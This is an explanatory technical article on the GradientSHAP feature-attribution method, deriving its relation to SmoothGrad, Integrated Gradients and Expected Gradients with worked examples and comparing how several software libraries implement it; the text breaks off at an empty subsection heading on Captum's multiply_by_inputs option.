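# GradientSHAP: feature attribution from noise-averaged gradients and random baselines

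## Attributions, baselines and the methods GradientSHAP combines

GradientSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. If an image classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", for example, GradientSHAP gives each pixel a number, positive if the pixel raised the gazelle score and negative if it lowered it. The numbers should roughly add up to a known total. This list of numbers is called an attribution, and the model's inputs, such as pixels, words or columns of a table, are called features. GradientSHAP works on models that have a gradient, in practice mostly neural networks.

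Most of GradientSHAP's behaviour follows from three older methods. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages them along a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the input being explained. Expected Gradients (EG) does the same for many randomly drawn baselines. GradientSHAP is EG with optional SmoothGrad noise.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, describes several uses for attributions. A developer can use them to find out why a network went wrong, and a doctor can see which part of a scan led an imaging model to its diagnosis. A rough ranking of the features may be enough for these uses, but the sizes of the attributions also matter in another of the paper's examples, a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features.

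The model $f$ maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a single number $f(x)$. For a classifier, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the score of one class before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. An attribution is a vector with $d$ entries, one per feature.

### What the plain gradient gets wrong

The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives. The entry $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Neural-network software computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network, so the gradient takes little computation.

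For a linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$, the gradient is the vector of weights, and $w_i x_i$ is a sensible measure of what feature $i$ contributed. Practitioners have long debugged linear models by looking at these products. The natural extension to deep networks is to multiply the gradient by the input, but a deep network is not linear, so its gradient at $x$ only describes how the output changes near $x$.

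Sundararajan and colleagues show how gradients can miss a feature's effect, using the one-feature model $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The model's output rises in step with $x$ until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0. A gradient-based attribution for $x$ is therefore also 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation, where a feature has a large overall effect but almost no derivative at the input being explained.

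The other fault is noise. A picture of an image classifier's gradient tends to have bright pixels scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked at where this noise might come from. They added one random perturbation with standard deviation 0.01 to an image, then moved from the original to the perturbed version in small steps while tracking the derivatives for a single pixel. A human could not tell the original from the perturbed version, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce smoothly varying derivatives, and in a network built from ReLUs the derivatives jump.

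This problem is worse in deeper networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), summarizing earlier work, says that input gradients "shatter toward white noise as depth grows".

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckled pixels might be central to how the network decides, and they present their own explanation as a conjecture. Still, their experiment shows that the gradient at one exact point can differ a lot from the gradient at a point nobody could distinguish from it, which is reason enough to average gradients.

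### Three ways to average

SmoothGrad averages over the neighbourhood of the input, and its purpose is to deal with derivatives that fluctuate sharply at small scales:

$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each feature, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws. In practice, one averages the gradients at $n$ noisy copies of the input. Averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so SmoothGrad is also the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over the same noise.

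The evidence for SmoothGrad in 2017 was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or IG. They had no ground truth to check the maps against, and did not claim to have any.

SmoothGrad does little to correct for saturation. In the one-feature model, at $x = 2$ and with $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy copy reaches the sloping part only if the noise falls more than two standard deviations below zero. SmoothGrad therefore returns about 0.02, although the true change in output was 1.

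IG goes after saturation directly, by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path point $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame, which involves an implicit comparison with what would have happened had the cause been absent. The baseline represents that absence. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. In the one-feature model with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an IG attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

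That agreement is no accident. IG satisfies completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To prove it, let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line, apply the chain rule, and integrate:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$$

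The proof needs $f$ to be continuous, and differentiable nearly everywhere along the line. ReLU networks are not differentiable at their kinks, but a kink that the line crosses at a single point does not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) also shows that IG on networks with ReLU and max functions coincides with IG on smooth approximations to those networks.

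Completeness alone does not justify IG's choice of a straight-line path. Any smooth path from baseline to input gives attributions with the same sum, but the split among the features can differ from path to path. The 2017 paper argued for the straight line on the ground that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four repaired sets of axioms that do single out IG within a class of methods. The case for the straight line therefore still stands, but it depends on which axioms one accepts.

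IG also leaves some of the noise in place because it averages gradients along only one line. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes the cancellation as incomplete. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues ran IG on noisy copies of an image, averaged the results, and judged the maps more coherent than those from IG alone. GradientSHAP is similar to this method but also uses random baselines.

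The reason for wanting one is the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the input has a difference of zero, and its attribution is zero whatever the gradients are. Smilkov and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background: multiply its gradients by pixel values, with black as 0, and the ball will never light up. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed EG so that no single reference input would have this power. EG averages IG over baselines from a distribution $D$, which in their case is the training data:

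$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. EG also satisfies completeness, because averaging both sides of IG's identity over $D$ makes the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output over the baselines. Suppose $D$ contains two equally weighted baselines, 0 and 0.5, in the one-feature model. IG gives 1 with the first baseline and 0.5 with the second, so EG gives their average, 0.75. This equals $f(x) = 1$ minus the average baseline output of 0.25.

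Writing the average over baselines and path points as one expectation means that EG can be estimated without computing a full integral for each baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that IG takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for a single baseline, so a thousand baselines would take 20,000 to 300,000. EG draws a baseline and a path point together, evaluates one gradient, and repeats as many times as the available computation allows. Erion and colleagues needed this efficiency because they wanted to use attributions during training, in a penalty that pushes a model towards, for instance, treating neighbouring pixels alike. They found that a single draw per training example was enough, because the errors average out over many examples. Explaining one prediction, however, requires averaging over many draws.

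The method of Erion and colleagues replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of $D$, so their claim that it avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline is a little generous. GradientSHAP also requires choosing $D$, as well as how much noise to add to $x$ before drawing the line.

### Where SHAP comes in, and who invented the method

The "SHAP" in GradientSHAP refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It credits each player with the average amount they add, over all the orders in which the players could join. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave volunteers an example in which three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and a group wins one dollar for each correct answer by its best scorer. The first man adds 5 dollars if he joins before the second and 1 if he joins after, so his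 share is 3. The second adds 4 or nothing, for a share of 2, and the third gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee applied the rule to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Features take the place of players, and the payoff for a group of features is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Exact calculation is impractical for an image, since ten thousand pixels can join in $10{,}000!$ orders. Averaging gradients takes far less computation, but how closely the result approximates the Shapley value depends on the model and on $D$.

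The components appeared in 2017: IG in March, Lundberg and Lee's paper in May and SmoothGrad in June. The combination first appeared as software. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.19.3 of the SHAP library, dated 7 July 2018, contained the first "fully functional" GradientExplainer, and support for PyTorch models followed that November. The one-line July entry does not describe the algorithm, so the tool's date is more certain than the formula's. On 25 June 2019, Erion and four colleagues, including Lundberg, posted their account of EG under the title *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (2019). They changed the title in a later revision and published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

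SHAP's developers write in their tutorial *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* that the expected gradients method in GradientExplainer "merges ideas from integrated gradients, SHAP, and SmoothGrad". The SmoothGrad part is a setting, off by default, that adds noise to the input. Expected gradients as Erion and colleagues define it does not include this noise.

GradientShap is Captum's name for the method. Captum is a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, and it listed GradientShap in its first release, version 0.1.0, in October 2019. The class documentation credits the implementation by SHAP's primary author, and the code uses Captum's existing SmoothGrad routine. Captum cites Lundberg and Lee for the method, as does the *gradient shap* page of Interpreto, a library for explaining language models.

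The reference to Lundberg and Lee's paper is wrong, or at best incomplete, because the paper's main text does not contain the method. It presents Kernel SHAP, Linear SHAP, Low-Order SHAP, Max SHAP and Deep SHAP, and discusses an older sampling scheme for Shapley values. None of these averages gradients at random points between a baseline and an input, and none adds Gaussian noise. The bibliography lists neither the IG paper nor SmoothGrad. The paper does define SHAP values, which GradientSHAP aims to estimate, and it makes two simplifying assumptions that Captum repeats for GradientShap, that features are independent and that the model is linear. Erion and colleagues give the formula for the version without noise, and the formula for the version with noise is in the libraries' documentation or code.

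Readers cannot tell from the name "GradientSHAP" whether a paper's method adds noise. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) write "Gradient SHAP aka Expected Gradients" in *Captum*, their paper on that library, and cite Erion and colleagues, which is a better citation than the one in their own code. Two recent papers also use the names this way. *X-CAL* (2026), on fluid mechanics, treats them as names for the same estimator, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on bank forecasting, defines Gradient SHAP with random baselines and random path points but no noise. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes Gaussian noise in its description. The two definitions agree when the noise is set to zero, but otherwise two papers that both report "GradientSHAP" can have computed different quantities.

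### Two things people mean by "stable"

Users reach for averaging because they want stable attributions, and the word covers two different properties.

Input stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe a measure of it, maximum sensitivity. Take every input $y$ within a small distance $r$ of $x$, and find the largest change in the attribution $\Phi$ relative to its size:

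$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\Phi(x)\|}$$

In practice the software samples nearby inputs at random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested IG on a film-review classifier with a radius of 0.03. They report values between 0.02 and 0.05 on six short sentences, which means the attributions moved by at most about 5 percent.

Run-to-run variation is how much the attribution changes when someone repeats the calculation on the same input with new random draws. According to SHAP's documentation, GradientExplainer's random seed controls the choice of baseline, the point between baseline and input, and the smoothing noise. Lundberg and Lee examined this variation for other estimators by repeating each estimate 200 times and plotting the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The plain gradient has no run-to-run variation, and neither does IG on a fixed grid of path points.

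The one-feature model shows that run-to-run variation and input stability are separate properties. With baseline 0 and random path points, a single-draw estimate of the attribution at $x = 2$ is either 2 or 0, with equal odds. The average of 100 draws has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so it still varies appreciably between runs. The exact attribution, however, is stable there: it is 1 at both $x = 2$ and $x = 2.01$. The plain gradient is the same on every run but unstable near $x = 1$, where it drops from 1 at 0.99 to 0 at 1.01.

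Run-to-run variation and input instability also have different remedies. Taking four times as many draws halves the run-to-run variation but does not change the input stability of the exact average that the draws approximate. Adding noise to the input can improve input stability but adds another source of randomness. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but it hides the run-to-run variation without reducing it. Anyone who measures maximum sensitivity with fresh random draws for each nearby input will count sampling error as sensitivity to the input.

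## How one GradientSHAP attribution is calculated

GradientSHAP repeats a small calculation many times and averages the results. Each repetition takes one gradient, at a random point on the line between a random baseline and a noisy copy of the input. If the model is simple enough, none of this needs a computer. Take one with two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1^2$$

Its gradient is $(x_2 + 2x_1,\ x_1)$. The input to explain is $x = (2, 1)$, where the output is 6. The baseline distribution $D$ contains two equally likely baselines, $(0, 0)$ with output 0 and $(1, 3)$ with output 4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each feature.

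### The steps

The user supplies the model, the input $x$, the distribution $D$ of baselines, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise, and the number of draws $n$. The quantity to explain must be a single number, but it doesn't have to be the model's final output. *X-CAL*, for example, applies the noise-free version of GradientSHAP to latent variables inside a network, and divides a latent variable's value among the grid points of a flow snapshot. Below, $b$ is a baseline drawn from $D$ and $e$ is the noise.

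1. Draw $e$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, separately for each feature, and add it to the input to get $x + e$.
2. Draw a baseline $b$ from $D$.
3. Draw a path point $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the gradient of $f$ at the point $b + \alpha(x + e - b)$.
5. Multiply the gradient, feature by feature, by the difference $x + e - b$.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with fresh draws until there are $n$ results, and average them.

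Suppose the first draw gives $e = (0.1, -0.2)$, $b = (1, 3)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The noisy input is $(2.1, 0.8)$, and its difference from the baseline is $(1.1, -2.2)$. The point halfway between the baseline and the noisy input is $(1.55, 1.9)$. The gradient there is $1.9 + 2 \times 1.55 = 5$ for the first feature and 1.55 for the second. Multiplying each feature's gradient by its difference gives contributions of 5.5 and −3.41.

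These two numbers sum to 2.09, which equals the change in output from 4 at the baseline to 6.09 at the noisy input. They match because $\alpha$ happened to be 0.5, and on any straight line through a quadratic model, the slope at the halfway point equals the average slope. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and the same noise and baseline, the contributions are 5.5 and −4.378, which sum to 1.122.

Step 5 puts the features on a common scale. A gradient entry is the change in output per unit of a feature, so multiplying it by a distance in that feature's units gives an amount of output. This makes it possible to add the contributions of a feature in dollars and a feature in years.

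Step 1 draws separate noise for every feature, but step 3 draws one $\alpha$ for all of them. The shared $\alpha$ keeps the point on the line between the baseline and the noisy input, which is why the average contributions add up to the change in output. For example, suppose $f = x_1^2 x_2$, the input is $(1, 1)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$, and there is no noise. A shared $\alpha$ gives average contributions of 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to the change in output of 1. If each feature had its own $\alpha$, the contributions would be 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to only 5/6. Captum's code draws one coefficient per noisy copy and uses it for every feature, even when the model takes several input arrays.

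The noisy input is used in both the point of step 4 and the difference of step 5. Written descriptions often don't make clear whether the "input" in step 5 includes the noise. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* multiplies the gradients by "the input–baseline difference", and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* has "gradients * (inputs - baselines)". In Captum's code, a general routine adds the noise and passes the noisy copy to an inner routine, which subtracts the baseline from that copy. The identities below fail if step 5 uses the clean difference $x - b$, so any other implementation should also use the noisy copy there.

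Rearranging the point in step 4 shows where the noise acts:

$$b + \alpha(x + e - b) = b + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha e$$

The gradient is evaluated at a point displaced by $\alpha e$ from the straight line between the baseline and the noiseless input. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the displacement has a standard deviation of 0.45 at $\alpha = 0.9$ but only 0.05 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so the noise smooths the gradient mostly near the input and hardly at all near the baseline.

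The noise, the baseline and the path point are independent, so the first three steps can be done in any order. Captum, for example, picks its baselines before it adds the noise. The $n$ repetitions are also independent, so software can process them as one batch. Each repetition needs one gradient, so *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* gives the total computation as the number of draws times the computation for one gradient. By contrast, the computation for an exact Shapley value roughly doubles with every feature added.

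### What the average converges to

The average of the draws is an estimate of this expectation:

$$\mathrm{GS}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I),\ b \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i + e_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x + e - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions of the whole calculation, its mean is $\mathrm{GS}_i(x)$ whatever the number of draws.

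To connect the formula to Integrated Gradients, hold $e$ and $b$ fixed and average over $\alpha$ alone. The factor $(x_i + e_i - b_i)$ does not contain $\alpha$, so it moves outside the average. The average of the derivative over a uniform $\alpha$ is its integral from 0 to 1. What remains is the IG formula, with $x + e$ as the input and $b$ as the baseline. Averaging over $e$ and $b$ then gives

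$$\mathrm{GS}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{e,\, b}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x + e,\ b)\big]$$

GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over paths from a random baseline to a noisy copy of the input. Expected gradients also uses random baselines but adds no noise to the input.

Running IG once from the mean baseline takes less computation than running it from each baseline and averaging the attributions, but it gives a different answer for most nonlinear models. In the example, the mean of the two baselines is $(0.5, 1.5)$. IG from that point gives $(5.625, -0.625)$, whereas averaging the two separate IG attributions gives $(5, -1)$. The sums also differ, 5 against 4, because the model's output at the mean baseline is 1, while its mean output over the baselines is 2. The shortcut is exact for a linear model with weights $w_i$. In that case the gradient is the same everywhere, the noise averages out, and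 the attribution of feature $i$ is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the mean baseline value of that feature.

One can also average over baselines first and then over noise. GradientSHAP is then the average of EG over noisy copies of the input, just as SmoothGrad is the average of the plain gradient over such copies. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that their averaging procedure could be applied to any gradient-based method, and Captum's code uses it this way.

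Smoothing an attribution differs from explaining the smoothed model. Applying EG to the smoothed model would add full-strength noise at every point of the path, including the baseline end, but none to the multiplier. In the two-feature example, the smoothed model is $f + 0.25$. The added constant doesn't change the gradients, so EG on the smoothed model still gives $(5, -1)$, whereas GradientSHAP gives $(5.25, -1)$.

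Several properties of IG carry over because GradientSHAP is an average of IG attributions:

- A feature that the model ignores has a zero gradient everywhere, so it gets zero in every draw.
- The attribution of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attribution, however differently their layers are arranged.

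Erion and colleagues list symmetry among the properties of EG, describing it as equal attributions for symmetric features with equal values. The definition in Sundararajan and colleagues also requires the two features to have equal values in the baseline. For a random baseline, the corresponding condition is that $D$ is symmetric in the two features. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, if the first feature averages 0 in $D$ and the second averages 0.5, the attributions are 1 and 0.5, although $f$ is symmetric in the two features. I would not call this a defect of the method, since the second attribution is smaller because that feature's value is less unusual relative to $D$, but the symmetry claim should state its condition.

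### What the attributions sum to

IG's completeness applies to each pair of ends separately. For a given noisy input and baseline,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x + e,\ b) = f(x + e) - f(b)$$

Averaging both sides over $e$ and $b$ gives the total for GradientSHAP:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{GS}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[f(x + e)\big] - \mathbb{E}_b\big[f(b)\big]$$

The attributions sum to the mean output over noisy inputs minus the mean output over baselines. The first term is the smoothed model's output at $x$, but the second term is not smoothed. An input compared with itself can therefore get a nonzero attribution. If $D$ held only the point $(2, 1)$ in the example, EG would give $(0, 0)$, but GradientSHAP would give $(0.25, 0)$.

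The derivation needs the same conditions as IG's, but noise makes the differentiability condition easier to meet. For example, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink along the whole line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so its gradient does not exist anywhere on that line. With noise added to the input, the probability of getting such a line is zero.

SHAP's documentation gives the sum of the attributions as the difference between "the expected model output and the current output". This is correct for EG and for the library's default of no noise. With smoothing turned on, the model's mean output over noisy inputs replaces the current output. The two outputs are close if the model is nearly linear over the range of the noise. Someone who checks the sum against $f(x)$ can mistake the difference between them for sampling error, but more draws will not remove it.

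The second term matters when you want to explain a particular comparison. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* considers a bank that wants to divide the gap between two forecasts among the inputs that changed. With a broad $D$, the attributions instead divide the gap between the new forecast and the average forecast over $D$. They add up to the gap between the bank's two forecasts when all of $D$'s weight is on the earlier run's inputs and there is no noise.

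For a finite number of draws, the sum is approximate. *X-CAL* describes completeness as holding "in expectation", and the draw with $\alpha = 0.9$ shows how far off a single draw can be. Permutation sampling avoids this error. It estimates Shapley values by switching inputs from their old to their new values one at a time, in random orders. The changes along each order add up to the full difference, so their average does too, even with few orders. GradientSHAP lacks that guarantee, but each draw needs only one gradient to cover all the features.

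### Exact values for the two-feature model

We start with no noise and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The point at $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, and the gradient there is $(5\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The average gradient over the path is $(2.5, 1)$. Multiplying it elementwise by the difference $(2, 1)$ gives an attribution of $(5, 1)$.

On the path from the baseline $(1, 3)$, the point at $\alpha$ is $(1 + \alpha, 3 - 2\alpha)$. The first gradient entry is 5 along the whole path, because the fall in $x_2$ cancels the rise in $2x_1$. The second entry is $1 + \alpha$, which averages 1.5. The input minus the baseline is $(1, -2)$, and multiplying each entry by the matching average gradient gives the attribution $(5, -3)$. The second feature's attribution is negative because the feature falls from 3 to 1 between the baseline and the input, and the output rises with that feature everywhere on the path.

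Averaging the two attributions gives $(5, -1)$. The first feature's attribution is 5 with both baselines, but the second's is 1 with one baseline and −3 with the other, and the average does not show this difference.

For the noisy version, write the noisy input as $z = x + e$. IG from $(0, 0)$ to $z$ is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} z_1 z_2 + z_1^2,\ \ \tfrac{1}{2} z_1 z_2\right)$$

The noise on the two features is independent, so $z_1 z_2$ still averages $2 \times 1 = 2$. The square $z_1^2$ averages $4 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$, because squared noise is never negative and so doesn't average to zero. The attribution becomes $(5.25, 1)$. The same calculation from $(1, 3)$ gives $(5.25, -3)$.

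| Noise | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 3) | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1), sum 6 | (5, −3), sum 2 | (5, −1), sum 4 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | (5.25, 1), sum 6.25 | (5.25, −3), sum 2.25 | (5.25, −1), sum 4.25 |

Every sum matches the identity. Without noise, the output at the input is 6, so the sums for the baselines with outputs 0 and 4 are 6 and 2. The mean baseline output is 2, so the sum for the average is 4. With noise, the mean output at the input end is $2 + 4.25 = 6.25$, so each sum increases by 0.25.

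The table can also be used to test a new implementation. With many draws, the attributions should settle near $(5.25, -1)$. If they settle near $(5, -1)$ with the noise switched on, the multiplier probably leaves out the noise.

### Which settings give IG, EG and SmoothGrad

If $\sigma = 0$, there is no noise and the method reduces to EG, the top right cell of the table. Sarpong and Commey call this formula GradientSHAP. If $D$ also has only one baseline, the method reduces to IG. The expectation then equals IG's integral, but the calculation still estimates it from random path points. With noise and a single baseline, the method is the combination of SmoothGrad and IG that Smilkov and colleagues tried. For the baseline $(0, 0)$, it gives $(5.25, 1)$.

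SmoothGrad itself takes two changes that no choice of $D$ or $\sigma$ can make. It evaluates gradients only at noisy copies of the input, and it does not multiply them by anything. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 takes care of the location, because the baseline cancels out of the point:

$$b + 1 \cdot (x + e - b) = x + e$$

The baseline is still in the multiplier, however. In the example, fixing $\alpha$ at 1 and keeping the multiplier gives $(8, -1)$, which sums to 7 instead of 4.25. The sum is larger because this calculation replaces the average gradient along the line with the gradient at the input end, where the model is steeper than average.

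Dropping the multiplier but leaving $\alpha$ random, as Captum does with `multiply_by_inputs=False`, does not give SmoothGrad either. Captum's documentation calls the result a "local" attribution, which is a little misleading because the gradients still come from all along the paths and depend on the baselines. In the example, the result is $(3.75, 1.25)$, the average of the mean gradients $(2.5, 1)$ and $(5, 1.5)$ on the two paths.

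With both changes, the formula no longer uses a baseline and becomes SmoothGrad's. For the example this gives $(5, 2)$, the same as the plain gradient at $x$, because the gradient of a quadratic model is linear, so the noise averages out. These are rates of change, and their sum of 7 has no particular meaning. Without points along the path, the method also loses its protection against saturation.

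## What software packages compute under the name

Unless the user changes the settings, a package's defaults determine which of these special cases GradientSHAP computes, and the defaults differ between packages. SHAP implements the method as GradientExplainer, and Captum implements it as GradientShap. InterpretDL, a library for models built with the PaddlePaddle framework, has separate versions for images and text. Interpreto covers language models, innsight is an R package, and FoXAI wraps Captum for image models. shap-go's *GradientSHAP* documentation describes a Go implementation.

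| Package | Default noise (standard deviation) | Default baselines | Default number of samples | Where the noise enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0 | None: the user supplies background data | 200 | Input |
| Captum | 0 | None: the user supplies them | 5 | Input |
| InterpretDL, images | 0.1 × the range of the image's values | Zeros | 5 | Input |
| InterpretDL, text | 0.1 × the mean embedding value | Zeros, with no alternative | 5 | Path point only |
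| Interpreto | 0.1 | `None`, which the documentation does not define | 10 | Baseline |
| innsight | No noise option | Zeros | 50 | Nowhere |
| shap-go | Optional | None: the user supplies background data | Not documented; examples use 300 to 1,000 | Path point |
| FoXAI | 0 | Random normal values | 5 | Input |

### SHAP and Captum with default settings

By default, SHAP and Captum both compute EG without SmoothGrad's noise, because `local_smoothing` in SHAP and `stdevs` in Captum are both 0. In Captum, the "noisy" copies are therefore identical to the input, and the five samples differ only in their baselines and path points. Captum's class description and its user guide, *Attribution Algorithms*, still include noise as a step of the method. A paper that uses Captum's defaults but takes its method description from this documentation will wrongly report that noise was added.

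GradientShap sets `stdevs` to zero by default, but NoiseTunnel, the general Captum noise routine it runs on, defaults to 1.0. With default settings, wrapping IG in NoiseTunnel adds a lot of noise to an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, while GradientShap adds none. The setting also has to be a decimal number, such as `1.0`, because `stdevs=1` raises an error.

When the user turns the noise on, both SHAP and Captum add it to the input. SHAP's image tutorial describes this step and sets `local_smoothing` to 0.5. SHAP's code, like Captum, then uses the noisy input to compute both the path point and the difference from the baseline. Given the same model, baselines and noise, the two packages therefore estimate the same quantity.

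The packages estimate it with very different precision, though. Captum's 5 samples leave about 6.3 times as much random error as SHAP's 200. An example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* shows how large the error can be. It uses a small network with three inputs, four samples, noise of 0.09 and baselines within a few thousandths of zero. The first feature of the first input gets −0.15, whereas IG from a baseline of zero gives −0.59. Calculating from the network's weights shows that GradientShap would settle near −0.42 with many draws. On average, the noise switches on a hidden unit that is off for the original input in about 36 percent of draws, but the printed numbers fit a run in which this happened in three draws out of four.

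Raising the number of samples in Captum increases memory use because GradientShap sends them all through the network at once. With 200 samples for each of ten images, the batch size is 2,000. SHAP processes its samples in batches of 50 by default. Captum's NoiseTunnel has an argument for splitting the work, but GradientShap does not use it. Users can instead make several smaller calls of equal size and average the results.

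SHAP explains every output of the model unless the user sets `ranked_outputs`, and each output needs its own gradients. With the default 200 draws, an image classifier with 1,000 classes needs 200,000 gradients per image. SHAP's tutorial limits the explanation to the top two classes. Captum explains a single output, which the user picks with `target`.

### How the other packages differ

InterpretDL's image version accepts one baseline per image and reuses it for every sample, instead of drawing baselines at random. It computes the combination of SmoothGrad and IG that Smilkov and colleagues tried. Unlike SHAP and Captum, it adds noise by default.

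innsight goes the other way. Its documentation gives GradSHAP as another name for Expected Gradients, and the manual page innsight's *ExpectedGradient* lists SmoothGrad as a separate method. If the user supplies no reference data, the baseline is all zeros, and the function is just estimating IG from 50 random path points. The package's IntegratedGradient function is a more direct way to get that.

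FoXAI keeps Captum's defaults for noise and samples. If the user passes no baselines, it draws two for each image in the batch, taking every value from a standard normal distribution. An image explained alone is therefore compared with only two images of random noise, and its attributions vary between calls because each call draws a new pair. Passing a fixed set of baselines removes this variation, whereas taking more samples doesn't, because each call still converges to the attribution for its own pair.

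Interpreto adds its noise to the baseline, which scatters random baselines around a fixed one. The noise therefore takes the place of $D$, and there is hardly any smoothing near the input. The documentation does not define the default baseline, so it seems wise to set one explicitly, as its example does with 0. Interpreto also averages the scores of the tokens (word pieces) in each word by default. A word's score is then smaller than the sum of its token scores, and the scores of all the words need not add up to the change in output. Summing the token scores instead avoids this.

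shap-go optionally adds noise to the path point itself, so the noise is equally strong all along the line. Its `WithLocalSmoothing` option sets the number of samples, and `WithNoiseStdev` sets the standard deviation of the noise. In SHAP, the similarly named `local_smoothing` is the standard deviation, so someone who copied a value of 5 from `WithLocalSmoothing` to `local_smoothing` would add noise with a standard deviation of 5.

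shap-go also estimates its gradients numerically. It moves each feature up and down by a tiny step, 0.0000001 by default, and compares the outputs. This works without access to the network's internals, but it takes two model evaluations per feature for every draw, or 20,000 for an image of 10,000 pixels. The default step is also too small for a network that calculates in 32-bit numbers, where rounding near 1 is about as large as the step.

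The text version of InterpretDL departs furthest from the formula in the previous section. It adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and scales the result by the path point. It then multiplies the gradients by the embeddings without noise, so the attributions no longer add up to the total derived in that section. The code sets the size of the noise to 0.1 times the mean of the embedding values, while the documentation also multiplies by their range. Embeddings contain both positive and negative numbers, so their mean can be close to zero, which makes the default noise almost disappear.

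Even with matching noise and baselines, two packages may explain different outputs. InterpretDL's image version explains the probability of a class by default. Interpreto explains the logit, which is the score before conversion to a probability. innsight leaves out the network's last activation function, so for a classifier it usually explains the logit too. SHAP and Captum explain whatever the supplied model returns. The choice changes the sum of the attributions, because a logit can rise from 5 to 10 while the probability barely changes.

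### Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` option

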